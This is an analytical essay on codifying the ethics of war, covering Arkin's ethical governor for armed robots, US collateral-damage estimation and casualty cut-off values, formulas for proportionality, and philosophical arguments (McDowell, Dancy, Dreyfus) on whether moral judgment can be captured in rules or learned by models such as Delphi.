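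Arkin and colleagues had built only part of the advisor. In their feasibility test, an experimenter posed as a naive user, and the software displayed the correct rules for two missions. They were still testing whether people who had been through the screens would follow the law more closely.

### The judgments in the inputs

Suppose the army in the invented strike installs the governor. The man with the second-hand phone scores 83, above the threshold of 80, so the system treats him as an identified combatant. His home isn't near a hospital or a shrine, so no prohibition applies. Headquarters has ordered attacks on listed combatants, which supplies the obligation. The expected toll of 4 is within the limit of 5. The governor applies every rule correctly and allows the strike.

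The adaptor does little better. Six bystanders are dead, one more than the limit. If the adaptor uses the placeholder weights and ignores damage to the house, these deaths raise the guilt number by 0.75 × (6 + 50) = 42. The man adds nothing because the system still classifies him as a combatant. If somebody corrected his status, there would be 7 dead civilians, two over the limit, and the increase would be 80.25.

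Arkin and colleagues acknowledge this dependence. They assume that a robot can identify targets accurately, but concede that this was beyond the state of the art in most situations. They treat it as an engineering problem because they expect sensors and computers to eventually outperform people. That is probably right for purely factual inputs, such as whether a man is holding a rifle.

Other inputs would still need judgment however good the sensors were. Under one branch of the governor, the robot should call friendly forces to take a target prisoner if he has surrendered or is wounded. Under the law of war, a wounded fighter is protected if his wounds leave him unable to defend himself and he makes no hostile move. A man who crawls towards a rifle might be about to fire it or to push it away. An engineer could write a rule that anyone within a metre of a weapon is still fighting, but the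 robot could then shoot a man too badly hurt to move away from his own rifle. In choosing that distance, the engineer would be judging how much danger soldiers should accept for a wounded enemy, years earlier and without seeing him.

The hospital rule in the prototype has a similar problem. It follows a provision of the Geneva Conventions that forbids attacking a civilian hospital in any circumstances. Under the next article, a hospital can lose its protection if it is used to commit acts harmful to the enemy, but only after a warning and, where appropriate, a reasonable time to comply. A programmer could add this exception, but then the machine would need criteria for what counts as a harmful act and how long is reasonable. Whether such additions ever end is part of the general dispute about codifying morality.

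The governor is most convincing when a map can supply its input. People can mark hospitals, shrines and schools in advance, and software can then block the release of any bomb whose blast would reach them, however tired or angry the crew is. That would be useful, but people would still have to judge who is a combatant.

When rules conflict, the governor always puts prohibitions ahead of obligations. The robot can satisfy every prohibition by doing nothing, so it never faces a choice in which every option is forbidden. This becomes a problem when doing nothing would be terrible. If gunmen beside a shrine were shooting into a crowd, a robot guarding the crowd would have to hold fire, because the cultural-property rule as written has no exception for this. Ross would have asked which duty was weightier in the circumstances. Under Arkin's design, the two people with the authority to override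 would have to answer that question while the gunmen kept shooting.

### Arkin's comparison with human soldiers

Arkin replies in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* that perfection is the wrong standard. He is convinced that a robot could behave better in battle than human soldiers do, though not perfectly. A robot needn't protect itself, so it can wait when it is unsure of a target. It could have better sensors than a person and combine information from more sources in less time. It has no fear or anger. It could watch the soldiers alongside it and report their violations. It also needn't suffer from "scenario fulfillment", the habit under stress of bending new information to fit existing beliefs, which he thinks contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

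The point about self-protection holds even for a fairly crude robot. The point about scenario fulfilment is weaker, because a chain of programs can do something very similar, as happened in the hypothetical strike once the man was on the list.

Arkin's evidence about people comes mainly from a 2006 survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq by the US Army Surgeon General's office. As he reports it, about 10% said they had hit or kicked non-combatants, or damaged property, when it wasn't necessary. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect, and 17% thought they should all be treated as insurgents. Well over a third would allow torture in some circumstances. 45% of soldiers and 60% of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person.

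According to HuffPost, officials said that the study covered the units most exposed to combat, so these alarming figures probably overstate misconduct in the force as a whole. They may also understate misconduct in those units, since some people won't admit to kicking a civilian even in an anonymous survey. Sources also differ on how many soldiers would report a comrade for killing or injuring an innocent person. Arkin's 45% implies that 55% would, whereas *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) gives 44% for the same survey.

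Most of the survey answers concern attitudes, and a soldier who despises civilians may still never shoot one unlawfully. The reported conduct is mostly insults, blows and damaged property, which a device that controls the release of missiles would not prevent. The survey gives no rate of wrongful killing or mistaken targeting, which a comparison with the governor would need, and Arkin had no such rate for robots either. The survey supports his claim that soldiers under strain often fall short of the law, but it can't show that machines would do better.

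It is also possible to improve the soldiers. The U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* announced that training would include more on battlefield ethics. Warner and colleagues found that no systematic programme existed by mid-2007, when the next survey showed similar levels of misconduct. A commanding general then ordered one. In sessions of 60 to 90 minutes, leaders discussed ethical problems with their own troops, using clips from films such as *Platoon*. The results from one brigade, alongside the 2006 figures for soldiers, were:

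| | 2006 survey | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged property unnecessarily | 13% | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| Hit or kicked a non-combatant unnecessarily | 6% | 6.1% | 3.3% |
| Would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person | 44% | 41.6% | 64.4% |

The fall in hitting and kicking could be due to chance. The study had no randomised control group and relied on what soldiers reported, so some of them may simply have learned which answers their leaders wanted. But soldiers who had spent longer in Iraq generally behaved worse, so the passage of time is unlikely to explain the improvement. An hour or so of discussion is much cheaper than a new class of robot. If it works even half as well as it appeared to in this study, a robot has to beat a higher human standard than the one Arkin used.

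Another finding helps his case. After adjusting for other factors, Warner and colleagues found that the amount of combat soldiers had seen still predicted mistreatment of non-combatants, while post-traumatic stress disorder did not. Repeated combat needn't make a robot angrier. But a mistake in its rules would affect every robot that shared them, and a lack of anger wouldn't prevent that.

### What became of the governor

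Arkin proposed this small project to the US Army Research Office in 2006 and received $300,000 over three years for a survey of opinion, a design and a proof of concept. He told Communications of the ACM that the project had been "a hard sell", and the magazine wrote that it was unclear whether or when the Defense Department planned to use the system. Arkin told Robohub that he believed the same framework could govern service robots. He and his student Jaeeun Shim later designed a version for a robot that mediates between patients with Parkinson's disease and their carers.

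As of 2026, there is no public sign that any armed force has put the governor on a weapon. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, returned to the subject in 2024 with a programme called ASIMOV. It aims to develop ways to measure how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous system would be to handle it. The programme does not build ethical software itself.

Arkin and colleagues kept opaque machine learning out of the governor's ethical components because they wanted an operator to be able to read every rule and know in advance what the robot might do. Targeting software has meanwhile gone in a direction that Arkin tried to avoid. Lavender, for example, used machine learning to pick out suspected militants.

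## Weighing civilian deaths against military advantage in numbers

Arkin's governor looked up the permitted civilian harm in a table, but somebody had to choose the values because the law of war doesn't specify them. Proportionality is probably that law's hardest rule to turn into a formula, because an attacker has to compare civilian deaths with military advantage, which nobody measures in deaths.

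### What "excessive" compares

Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I forbids an attack that may be expected to cause incidental "loss of civilian life, injury to civilians, damage to ...", or a combination of these, if the harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck conclude from state practice that the rule is also customary law, both in civil wars and in wars between states. It therefore binds countries that never ratified the treaty.

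*JUSTICE* (2025) interprets the drafters' choice of "excessive" rather than "disproportionate" as accepting that some civilian losses are unavoidable. The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, sets a higher bar for criminal conviction by requiring that the harm be "clearly excessive". An ICRC expert meeting report notes that even harm that is not excessive is unlawful if the attacker neglected feasible precautions.

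Civilian deaths and military advantage have no common unit, unlike a bill and a budget, which can be compared because both are in pounds. The deaths come as a number, while the advantage might be a bridge that the enemy can't use for a week. They also don't fit the image of a pair of scales, which Boogaard (2019) calls tempting in *Proportionality in International Humanitarian Law*. On scales, neither side is excessive as long as they balance, but this works because everything placed on them has weight.

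Lawyers who apply the rule don't agree on how much civilian harm is excessive relative to the military advantage. In April 2007, on a training course for US Army lawyers before a deployment to Iraq, Wright asked a panel whether there was any consensus on what "excessive" meant. The panelists were a legal planner from the Israeli military, a legal adviser from the ICRC and an American commentator. Their answers ranged from damage that would "shock the conscience" to damage that was merely unreasonable.

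### How the US military estimates casualties

Armed forces already estimate one side of the comparison, the expected harm to civilians. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), which the US military has since replaced with a classified version, sets out five questions to answer before an attack. Has somebody positively identified the target? Are there civilians or protected objects within range of the weapon's effects? Would a different weapon or method spare them and still do the job? If not, how many casualties are likely? Would the harm be excessive, and does a higher commander need to decide?

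The analyst starts by drawing a hazard area around the target, wide enough for almost any conventional weapon. If it contains nothing civilian, the estimate is "low" and the analysis stops. Otherwise the analyst tries particular weapons and fuzes, which usually have smaller hazard areas. At first the boundary lies where a person standing in the open has less than a 10% chance of a serious wound. Later the analyst considers bombs that explode underground or inside the target, and how well nearby buildings would stand up to the blast. If civilians are still within the hazard area after all this, the analyst works out a number for each building:

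casualties = (affected floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

The casualty factor is either 1 or 0.25. For people indoors it is generally 1 if part of their building lies in the inner half of the hazard radius, and 0.25 if the building reaches only the outer half. Suppose 2,000 square feet of the house next door lie in the outer half, and 8 people sleep in every 1,000 square feet:

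(2,000 ÷ 1,000) × 8 × 0.25 = 4

The program in the invented strike could have reached its estimate of 4 deaths this way if it treated every casualty as a death, though the Joint Chiefs also count the injured as casualties. If the house had stood a little closer, the factor would have been 1 and the estimate 16.

The method leaves out passers-by, bombs that malfunction, and secondary explosions, such as when a bomb sets off a weapons store. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn against presenting the result as a precise count. They also note in a footnote that most incidents of collateral damage come from misidentified targets. Estimating casualties among the neighbours could not have corrected the mistake about the man with the second-hand phone.

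The accuracy of the estimates is also unclear. A 2018 study quoted in Defense Daily found that nobody had ever calibrated the process against real results. Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, told the publication that his team had used old census figures. The Pentagon replied that it regularly updates the method but that statistics on how well a single tool works are generally not practical. Larry Lewis, a co-author of the 2018 study, strongly disagreed. He seems right that such statistics are needed, because without comparing predicted and actual tolls, nobody can tell whether an estimate of four usually means two casualties or eight.

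An American strike in Mosul in March 2017 shows how far the expected number of civilian deaths can be from the real one. A bomb aimed at two snipers set off explosives that Islamic State had planted in the building, and more than 100 civilians died. The commander who approved the strike did not know civilians were inside. The investigating officer concluded that the commander would have refused if he had known.

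### Casualty cut-off values

For years the US military compared such estimates with a "non-combatant casualty cut-off value" to determine who could approve a strike. Under the 2015 instruction, only the Secretary of Defense or the President could approve a strike whose estimate exceeded the value, unless they had delegated the decision. A lower commander could decide on other strikes, but still had to judge whether the harm would be excessive. With a cut-off of five, that commander should have refused a strike expected to kill four civilians for a trivial gain. The Secretary could have approved one expected to kill twelve if the military advantage was great enough.

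People often treat a limit on expected civilian deaths, known as an NCV, as permission to strike. Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer, told Defense Daily how the practice of setting these limits began. On 7 October 2001 a drone found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar in Kandahar. A military lawyer objected that the four people around him might be civilians, and Omar drove away. Some months later Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, held a conference to agree on numbers in advance. A general could then say, in Gersten's words, "NCV value of 6. There's 4. I'm in." This is one officer's recollection, but it suggests the number was meant to end the argument about proportionality. The officers who described the limits in Gaza reported a similar effect.

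Referring a decision to a higher rank is not always much of a check either. Gersten recalled phoning the head of Central Command at night to ask for a value of 15, and said the answer was yes "100 times out of 100".

The limit on expected civilian deaths was 30 in Iraq in 2003, and zero for most targets during much of the Obama administration. David Deptula, a retired general, objected that zero went far beyond what the law required and gave Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. Chris Woods of Airwars, which monitors civilian harm, said there was strong evidence that lower limits led to fewer civilian deaths. He may be right, but commanders who set a low limit probably take more care in other ways too, so it is hard to isolate the limit's effect.

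### US policy since 2018

The Pentagon dropped cut-off values from its doctrine in 2018 because it "did not find them to be either effective or useful", a spokesman told Defense Daily. There is no public sign that it has brought them back, though orders for a particular operation could contain an undisclosed limit.

In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a broader programme, Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response, with a centre to collect data on strikes and advisers in the regional commands. In early 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth offered commanders three options for cutting it, according to ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (2026). Nine chose the mildest and two refused all three. Hegseth cut more than most of them wanted and left only a handful of staff. The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War*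 reports that the centre went from 40 people to nine, with one specialist remaining at Central Command. According to Turse's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026), the Pentagon also scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work.

RecentlyHeard's *A Tragedy In Iran Might Persuade Hegseth To Change Course* reports that Pentagon officials were considering restoring up to half of the lost posts after an American strike killed almost 170 people, most of them children, at a school in Minab, Iran. The planners never received the information that the former military building had become a school. The Pentagon's inspector general had found that the cuts may have broken the law. ProPublica's *Empty Seat* reports that the United States stayed away from a meeting of the international group on civilian harm that it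 had co-founded, although a spokesperson had said that the department "remains committed" to the work. The legal test has not changed, but the United States now has far fewer people to supply and check the numbers used in it.

### A formula with a weight for each death

The simplest formula for the comparison permits an attack if A is at least w × H, where A is the military advantage in points, H is the expected number of civilian deaths, and w is the number of points needed to justify one death.

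Suppose headquarters values the killing of a junior fighter at 20 points. In the invented strike, H is 4. If w is 4, the deaths count for 16 points and the formula permits the strike, but if w is 6, they count for 24 and the formula forbids it. The verdict changes at 5, although the facts of the strike stay the same. The moral question is how high w should be, and people have to answer it before they can use the formula.

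The 20 points for a junior fighter are no more objective. If a planner accepts a w of 6 but thinks the fighter is worth 30 points, the formula permits the strike again. A program that inferred w from past approvals would just copy the earlier commanders' value.

The formula can still help a hurried officer notice things he might otherwise miss. The figure of 20 points applies only if the man is a fighter. In the invented region, 15,790 people score between 80 and 90, and only 9,000 of them, or 57%, are combatants. If killing a civilian brings no advantage, the expected advantage of striking someone in that range is 0.57 × 20, or 11.4 points. The expected civilian deaths rise to 4.43, because there is a 43% chance that the target is a civilian too. The strike now fails the formula's test at any w above about 2.6, so even the planner with a w of 4 should refuse.

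### Rare disasters and repeated strikes

An average death toll can obscure a small chance of a catastrophe. Suppose one strike is certain to kill 4 civilians, while another has a 10% chance of killing 40 and otherwise kills nobody. Both have an expected toll of 4, so the formula gives them equal weight. A commander might prefer the second because it will probably harm no one. Another might refuse it because 40 deaths could wipe out most of a village, which seems worse than the same number of deaths scattered across a country.

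The treaty's word "expected" doesn't obviously settle this. The second strike's average toll is 4, its most likely toll is zero, and its worst is 40. An engineer could add a penalty for large disasters, but would then have to choose another moral number, in addition to w, for how much worse 40 deaths in one strike are than ten separate strikes that kill 4 each.

Fixed limits apply to each strike separately, and the process includes no check on total civilian deaths. A limit of 5 deaths per strike allows 500 deaths in 100 strikes, even if nobody would have approved a single operation that killed 500 civilians and 100 junior fighters. Killing the hundredth junior fighter may also bring less military advantage than killing the first if the group is already beaten or can replace him within a week.

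A cap on the whole campaign would address this but create a different problem. Once an army had used up its allowance on unimportant targets, it would have to forgo a strike that would kill one bystander but stop a massacre. A person reviewing the campaign could notice either problem and change course. A program could do the same if someone had specified how the value of each strike depends on the ones before it, but that is much harder to write down than a limit of 5.

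### Whether lives and advantage can be compared

Some philosophers would object that no correct w exists because the two values are incommensurable, meaning that neither is greater and they are not equal. Joseph Raz's test for this, from *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), applies to war roughly as follows. Suppose a commander has thought hard about whether capturing a hill justifies four deaths and can't say that either consideration outweighs the other. If they were exactly equal, any small improvement in one should decide the question, but learning that the army would take the hill ten minutes sooner probably wouldn't.

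Extreme cases suggest that civilian deaths and military advantage can sometimes be compared. Killing 200 residents of a block of flats to get one sentry would plainly be excessive. Most people who accept that war can ever be justified would also accept one civilian death to destroy a missile about to hit a city. Ruth Chang has argued, about hard choices in general, that two options can be comparable even when neither is better and they are not equal, in which case she calls them "on a par". Others attribute the difficulty of less extreme cases to vague words. The commander may also simply not know enough about what a target is worth.

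It might help to measure the military advantage in lives as well. If capturing the hill would save an expected ten soldiers, the commander can compare ten deaths with four. This works best when the attack stops an imminent killing, and less well when the aim is to regain territory or free a population. Someone would also still have to decide whether an army may count its own soldiers for more than the other side's civilians.

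If the values are only roughly comparable, w is a range, and some attacks will fall inside it. Whether to permit those attacks is also a moral decision. They are arguably not "excessive", since the harm does not clearly exceed the advantage, but a more cautious army could forbid them on the ground that anyone proposing an attack that would kill bystanders should have to show that the advantage outweighs the harm.

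### Experts who disagree

This would matter little in practice if experienced people reached similar verdicts. Daniel Statman, a philosopher at the University of Haifa, told the Israel Democracy Institute that everyone recognises the intentional killing of civilians as murder, but that cases are less clear when armies attack legitimate targets and foresee civilian deaths. In *Unreliable Protection* (2020), Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues tested how reliably people apply the proportionality rule. Their participants were legal and moral experts in 11 countries, military officers in two countries, and laypeople.

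The researchers looked at whether experts gave similar answers, whether the answers depended on factors that ought to matter, and whether the experts resisted biases. Unlike laypeople, experts and officers responded well to the relevant factors, but the experts did not agree with one another. A follow-up article, *In Bello Proportionality*, describes the experts' disagreement about how many civilians an attack may kill as wide enough to cast serious doubt on their ability to give practical guidance.

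Consistency is a reason to use a formula, but it can't be the only test. It seems unfair for a family's survival to depend on which adviser is on duty. A program would treat identical cases identically, and its decisions wouldn't vary with tiredness or a bad morning. But a program with a w of 0.1 would also be perfectly consistent, and it would approve massacres.

Suppose a lawyer would accept at most 2 civilian deaths in an attack and an officer would accept at most 10. If both value the military advantage at 20 points, the lawyer's w is 10 points per death and the officer's is 2. Or they could share a w of 4 but disagree about the advantage, with the lawyer valuing it at 8 points and the officer at 40. We cannot tell from the number of deaths each would accept whether they disagree about w or about the advantage. Better intelligence might narrow a disagreement about the advantage, but it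 would not narrow one about w.

Participants in the experiment responded to the right factors but gave very different numbers, so they may well agree that more advantage can justify more harm but disagree about w, the rate of exchange. That would support the general form of the formula but not any particular value of w. Averaging the experts' answers would produce a value, but it would have no special moral authority. A government could choose and publish a w, much as it sets a speed limit. Its own officers would then at least be consistent, though most of the civilians whose deaths it weighs would live in another country and have no vote.

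*In Bello Proportionality* turns instead to virtue ethics, which bases moral judgment mainly on the character of the person acting. This approach may describe a conscientious commander better than the formula does, but it gives a programmer nothing to calculate. A commander who wants to know whether four deaths are too many will probably also find it vague.

A formula could still help even if no one settles on a single weight. If reasonable values of w run from the officer's 2 to the lawyer's 10, all of them permit an attack worth 20 points if it would kill at most 2 civilians, and all forbid it if it would kill 11 or more. Software could block the attacks that every value forbids, so that people could spend their time on the cases in between, such as the invented strike with 4 expected deaths.

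## Testing whether moral judgment can be codified at all

An engineer whose rule gives a wrong answer can add an exception, as the law does for hospitals that shelter gunmen. Several philosophers have argued that adding exceptions would never produce a list of rules that got every case right, however long the engineer kept going. Their arguments differ, and a reply that defeats one may not defeat the others.

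### McDowell on why a good person's outlook resists rules

McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, starts from what a kind person is able to do. She notices when a situation calls for kindness. She also notices when sparing someone's feelings would be wrong because somebody else has a right that matters more. A kind examiner, for instance, doesn't raise a friend's mark. Kindness therefore involves a sense of fairness and, by the same reasoning, a sense of everything else that might matter. McDowell treats all this as one complex sensitivity, rather like perception. His argument that nobody could write it down goes roughly as follows:

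1. If a good person's outlook were codifiable, there would be a set of rules whose mechanical application always matched her considered verdicts.
2. However carefully someone drafts the rules, cases will turn up in which applying them mechanically strikes her as wrong, and not because she has changed her mind.
3. So her outlook is not codifiable.

The argument depends almost entirely on premise 2, and McDowell offers little direct proof of it. He cites Aristotle's view that generalisations about conduct hold only for the most part, and he thinks an unprejudiced reader will find it implausible that any adult's morality fits a code. The history of legal drafting gives him some support, but the failure of every code so far doesn't show that all future ones would fail.

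McDowell spends most of his effort rebutting one reason for rejecting premise 2. Many people feel that a good person's verdicts must follow a rule, even if she can't state it, because otherwise nothing would make the verdicts consistent. He answers with an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A pupil who has learned to "add 2" writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and continues correctly up to 1,000. Then he writes 1,004 and 1,008, and insists that he is going on in the same way.

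Everything the pupil wrote up to 1,000 fits both the rule "add 2" and the rule "add 2 up to 1,000, then add 4". No finite stretch of his behaviour could have shown which rule he had grasped. We are still rightly confident that ordinary pupils won't start adding 4 after 1,000. McDowell thinks we are confident because we share their sense of what is similar to what, not because we have detected a rule at work in their minds. If arithmetic doesn't need a hidden guarantee of consistency, it seems unfair to require one for morality.

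McDowell's example shows that consistent judgment doesn't require a statable rule, but it leaves open whether morality has one. Adding 2 is about as codifiable as anything could be, and a pocket calculator can do it. McDowell accepts that a general rule can explain each step in a number series. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) adds that if the same worry applies to every concept and all reasoning, moral principles may be no worse off than the rules of logic, which would satisfy followers of Kant.

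McDowell's account of hard cases is more troubling for a programmer. Suppose two officers watch the same footage of a running man who has dropped his rifle, and disagree about whether he is surrendering. When the arguments run out, one of them can only say, "You simply aren't seeing it." Someone who thinks moral judgment can be codified will tell her to state the rule she is relying on or admit that she is just choosing what to call the man's behavior. McDowell thinks she need not do either. In his view, she may be right, and she may persuade her colleague by describing the scene differently or reminding him what the concept of surrender is for, although neither would prove her right.

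That seems a fair description of how people argue. But a programmer can't turn "look again" into an instruction, and McDowell gives anyone reviewing the officers' decision no independent way to tell an officer who sees the situation correctly from one who merely feels sure.

He also denies that a good person always weighs reasons against each other. In his example, a courageous person who stays at her post doesn't treat the danger in that situation as a reason to leave, not even an outweighed one. A formula that multiplies expected deaths by a weight counts every consideration in every case. A programmer could set a weight to zero in some circumstances, but would have to list those circumstances.

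### Dancy on facts that change sides

Jonathan Dancy's argument concerns those circumstances. He defends holism about reasons, the view that a fact which counts in favour of an act in one case may count for nothing in another, or count against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* gives the example of illegality, which is usually a reason not to do something but can be a reason to do it for someone protesting against a law that interferes in private life. Nate Jackson (2016), in *Moral Particularism and the Role of Imaginary Cases*, reports Dancy's example that having borrowed a book is normally a reason to return it to the lender, but not if the lender turns out to have stolen it.

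War has similar cases. The fact that a man is an enemy fighter is normally a reason to attack him. Once he has surrendered, that fact is no longer any reason to attack him and becomes a reason to take him prisoner and protect him.

Holists claim that context can change what a fact is a reason for, not just whether other reasons outweigh it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue. For someone who knows he has taken it, the fact that a thing looks red is a reason to think it is blue, rather than a weak reason to think it is red.

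Not all of Dancy's examples are equally convincing. In another case that Jackson describes, a father pulls a pin out of his daughter's heel, and the pain is supposed not to count against what he does. But a painless method would have been better, so the pain does seem to count against pulling the pin out, and the benefit outweighs it.

As an argument against codes, holism needs a premise about what codes are like:

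1. A moral code gives each relevant fact a fixed role, so that lying, for example, always counts against an act.
2. Facts do not have fixed roles.
3. So no moral code is correct.

Generalists, who think morality depends on principles, mostly attack premise 1. A rule can include the circumstances in which a fact changes its role. For example, the fact that a man is an enemy fighter counts in favour of attacking him unless he has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight. Arkin's governor had a branch for this rule. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, among others, point out that the roles of facts could vary from case to case in a regular way.

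Holists have names for these variations. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a remark's humour is a reason to make it only if the audience will enjoy it, so a receptive audience is an "enabler". If the remark is also offensive, the offence may be a "defeater", which means the humour is no longer a reason to make it. An unduly sombre mood may be an "intensifier", which makes the humour a stronger reason. If the list of enablers, defeaters and intensifiers is finite, a programmer could in principle include them all.

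Particularists therefore have to add that the list of exceptions never ends. A fighter who raises his hands in surrender is protected unless he is faking, but someone may have forced him to fake it, and he may be twelve years old. Such exceptions to exceptions don't prove that the list is endless, since tax codes have them too and are finite.

Dancy's fallback is that even if some set of principles did fit all the cases, holism would make this a "cosmic accident". Generalists reply that this depends on what goodness and rightness are. An engineer might not mind an accident, since the list would still work, but she would have no reason to expect to find such a list or to trust it in a case nobody had yet considered.

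### Principles that still need judgment

Many defenders of principles never claimed that anyone could apply them mechanically. Hooker accepts in *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000) that telling whether a rule applies can take sensitivity, imagination and interpretation. He also argues against particularism that people who decided without principles would be hard to predict, and so hard to trust. If commanders decided every case afresh, a family couldn't know whether sheltering in a hospital would make them safer.

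McKeever and Ridge hold that a wise person can reliably judge cases unlike any she has met. They argue that this is possible only if a finite number of facts can serve as reasons, and a finite number of enablers and defeaters affect those reasons in regular ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several replies. Mark Schroeder objects that people regularly gain knowledge in other areas without principles. Others doubt that anyone is as wise as the argument requires. An experienced person may judge a wide range of cases well but still fail in an utterly new one, and this more modest skill doesn't require a complete set of principles.

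Richard Holton's version of a principle shows why none of this helps an engineer much. He reads "lying is wrong" as "if an act is a lie, and that's it, then it is wrong", where "that's it" means that, given the facts, no other principle supersedes this one. The principle now has no exceptions, but applying it requires the ability to tell that nothing else in the situation makes a difference, and a code was supposed to replace that ability. Generalists may well be right that morality consists of principles, but it could still fail to be codifiable, because a person without moral insight couldn't use them.

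### Dreyfus on experts who leave rules behind

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an early critic of artificial intelligence, and his brother Stuart, an engineer, doubted that rules even describe what skilled people do. Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1991), in *Towards a phenomenology of ethical expertise*, divide the growth of a skill into five stages, with driving and chess as their examples:

| Stage | How a driver behaves |
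|---|---|
| Novice | Changes gear at a fixed speed, and stalls a loaded car on a hill |
| Advanced beginner | Changes gear when the engine sounds as if it is racing or straining, having heard examples |
| Competent | Weighs up speed, road surface and urgency on a bend, decides he is going too fast and chooses what to do |
| Proficient | Senses at once that he is going too fast, but still has to work out whether to brake |
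| Expert | Lifts his foot off the accelerator without thinking about it |

They tested the last stage on Julio Kaplan, an international chess master. He played at five seconds a move against a slightly weaker master while adding numbers that he heard as beeps, at about one a second. He still more than held his own. They tested only one player, but the result suggests that an expert can play well with almost no conscious analysis.

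If the model of skill is correct and ethical conduct is a skill, ethical conduct should develop in the same way. A child who has learned "never lie" might tell a killer where her friend is hiding. After the friend's death, she would adopt a better maxim, such as never lying unless the truth might get someone seriously hurt. That maxim would sometimes fail too. Eventually she would lie or tell the truth as the situation required, without consulting any rule. On this view, a machine that follows moral rules never gets much beyond the stage at which the child still relies on them.

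The weakness in this argument is that people can follow rules without being aware of them. McKeever and Ridge point out that speakers just "see" that a sentence is ungrammatical, even if grammar has rules. A different method may also perform as well as intuition. Chess programs that calculate have beaten the best grandmasters since the 1990s, so it was a mistake to infer from grandmasters' reliance on intuition that calculation could never match them.

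Chess has a clear result, and so does driving, since a driver either gets round the bend or skids off the road. Dreyfus and Dreyfus concede that ethics has no such clear result. They say expert ethical conduct seems to be whatever accepted experts do and approve of, which they call circular but not viciously so. A learner also has to feel the right regret when things go badly.

The officer in the hypothetical strike gets no such lesson. The army records the man with the second-hand phone as a combatant, so the officer will conclude that 40 seconds was enough. Several hundred such approvals would make him fast and confident, which on the Dreyfus account can feel much like expertise.

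### The pattern that learners must be picking up

Some generalists have turned the way people learn into an argument against particularism. Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, begin with a broken promise. At first we think that breaking it was wrong. Then we hear that it was necessary to save a life, and we change our minds. Later we learn that many more people died because of it, and we return to our original verdict. Our moral judgment follows the descriptive facts as they come in. Their argument, in outline, is this:

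1. Two acts cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some descriptive fact.
2. People learn to use "right" and "wrong" from a finite number of examples and then apply the words to new cases.
3. They could not do this unless right acts shared a pattern that the examples display.
4. So there is a pattern.

Particularists usually accept premise 1, which philosophers call supervenience. They tend to resist premise 3, and McDowell had already sketched an alternative to it. A pupil sees what to do in a few cases and hears some explanation, which sharpens a sense of similarity she already has from human nature and a shared way of life. On this view, cruel acts might have nothing in common except that they are cruel, and someone who couldn't recognize cruelty could never tell them apart from other acts. In *Shapelessness and predication*, Tsu concludes that Jackson, Pettit and Smith have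 given no compelling argument against this possibility.

Even if the pattern argument succeeds, it shows only that there is a function, in the mathematical sense, that pairs every possible description with a verdict. That function need not be short. If 20 yes-or-no facts could matter, a table of verdicts would need a row for each of their 2^20, or 1,048,576, combinations. With 100 such facts, it would need more than 10^30 rows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that both sides generally refuse to call such a list a moral principle, because it is full of irrelevant detail and explains nothing.

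A finite object may be able to compute a function that nobody can state. A good person's brain is finite, and it produces verdicts on cases she has never seen, but nobody would expect to find a readable list of rules inside it. McDowell allows that a physiological mechanism might explain what people do, but he argues against the idea that a rule in the mind keeps them consistent. His argument therefore gives no reason to think that an artificial network couldn't compute much the same function as the brain.

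### What trained models have learned

The objection to moral codes doesn't apply to trained models, because nobody has to state the rule they follow. Dancy's examples don't rule them out either. A large network's response to one fact can depend on all the others, so the same fact can count for a verdict in one case and against it in another.

But Wittgenstein's example of the pupil raises a practical problem for training a network, because countless functions agree on any finite set of training cases and disagree elsewhere. Children may go on as their teachers do because they share human bodies and an upbringing. A network has neither, although it may have been trained on a great deal of human writing. The only way to find out whether it will go on as its trainers intended (with 1,002) or as the pupil did (with 1,004) is to test it on cases that differ from its training.

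The best-known early attempt was Delphi, which researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released in 2021. Jiang and colleagues trained it on 1.7 million of people's moral judgments about everyday situations (*Can Machines Learn Morality?*, 2021). Human raters accepted up to 92.1% of its verdicts, against 52.3% for GPT-3, a general language model without that training. Delphi could adjust its verdicts to some changes in circumstances. It called killing a bear wrong, killing one to save your child acceptable, and killing one to please your child wrong. Yet users soon found that it would approve of genocide if they added that it would make everybody happy. Delphi had apparently learned that such phrases usually go with harmless acts.

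General chatbots have since overtaken Delphi, and their moral judgments can seem to match people's almost completely. *Can AI Language Models Replace Human Participants?* (Dillion et al., 2023) reported a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios and people's average ratings. A correlation that high means the model ranked the scenarios in nearly the same order as people did, but the ratings themselves could still differ. A model that rated every act too leniently by the same small amount could still score a perfect 1. The agreement may also partly reflect published scenarios in the model's training data.

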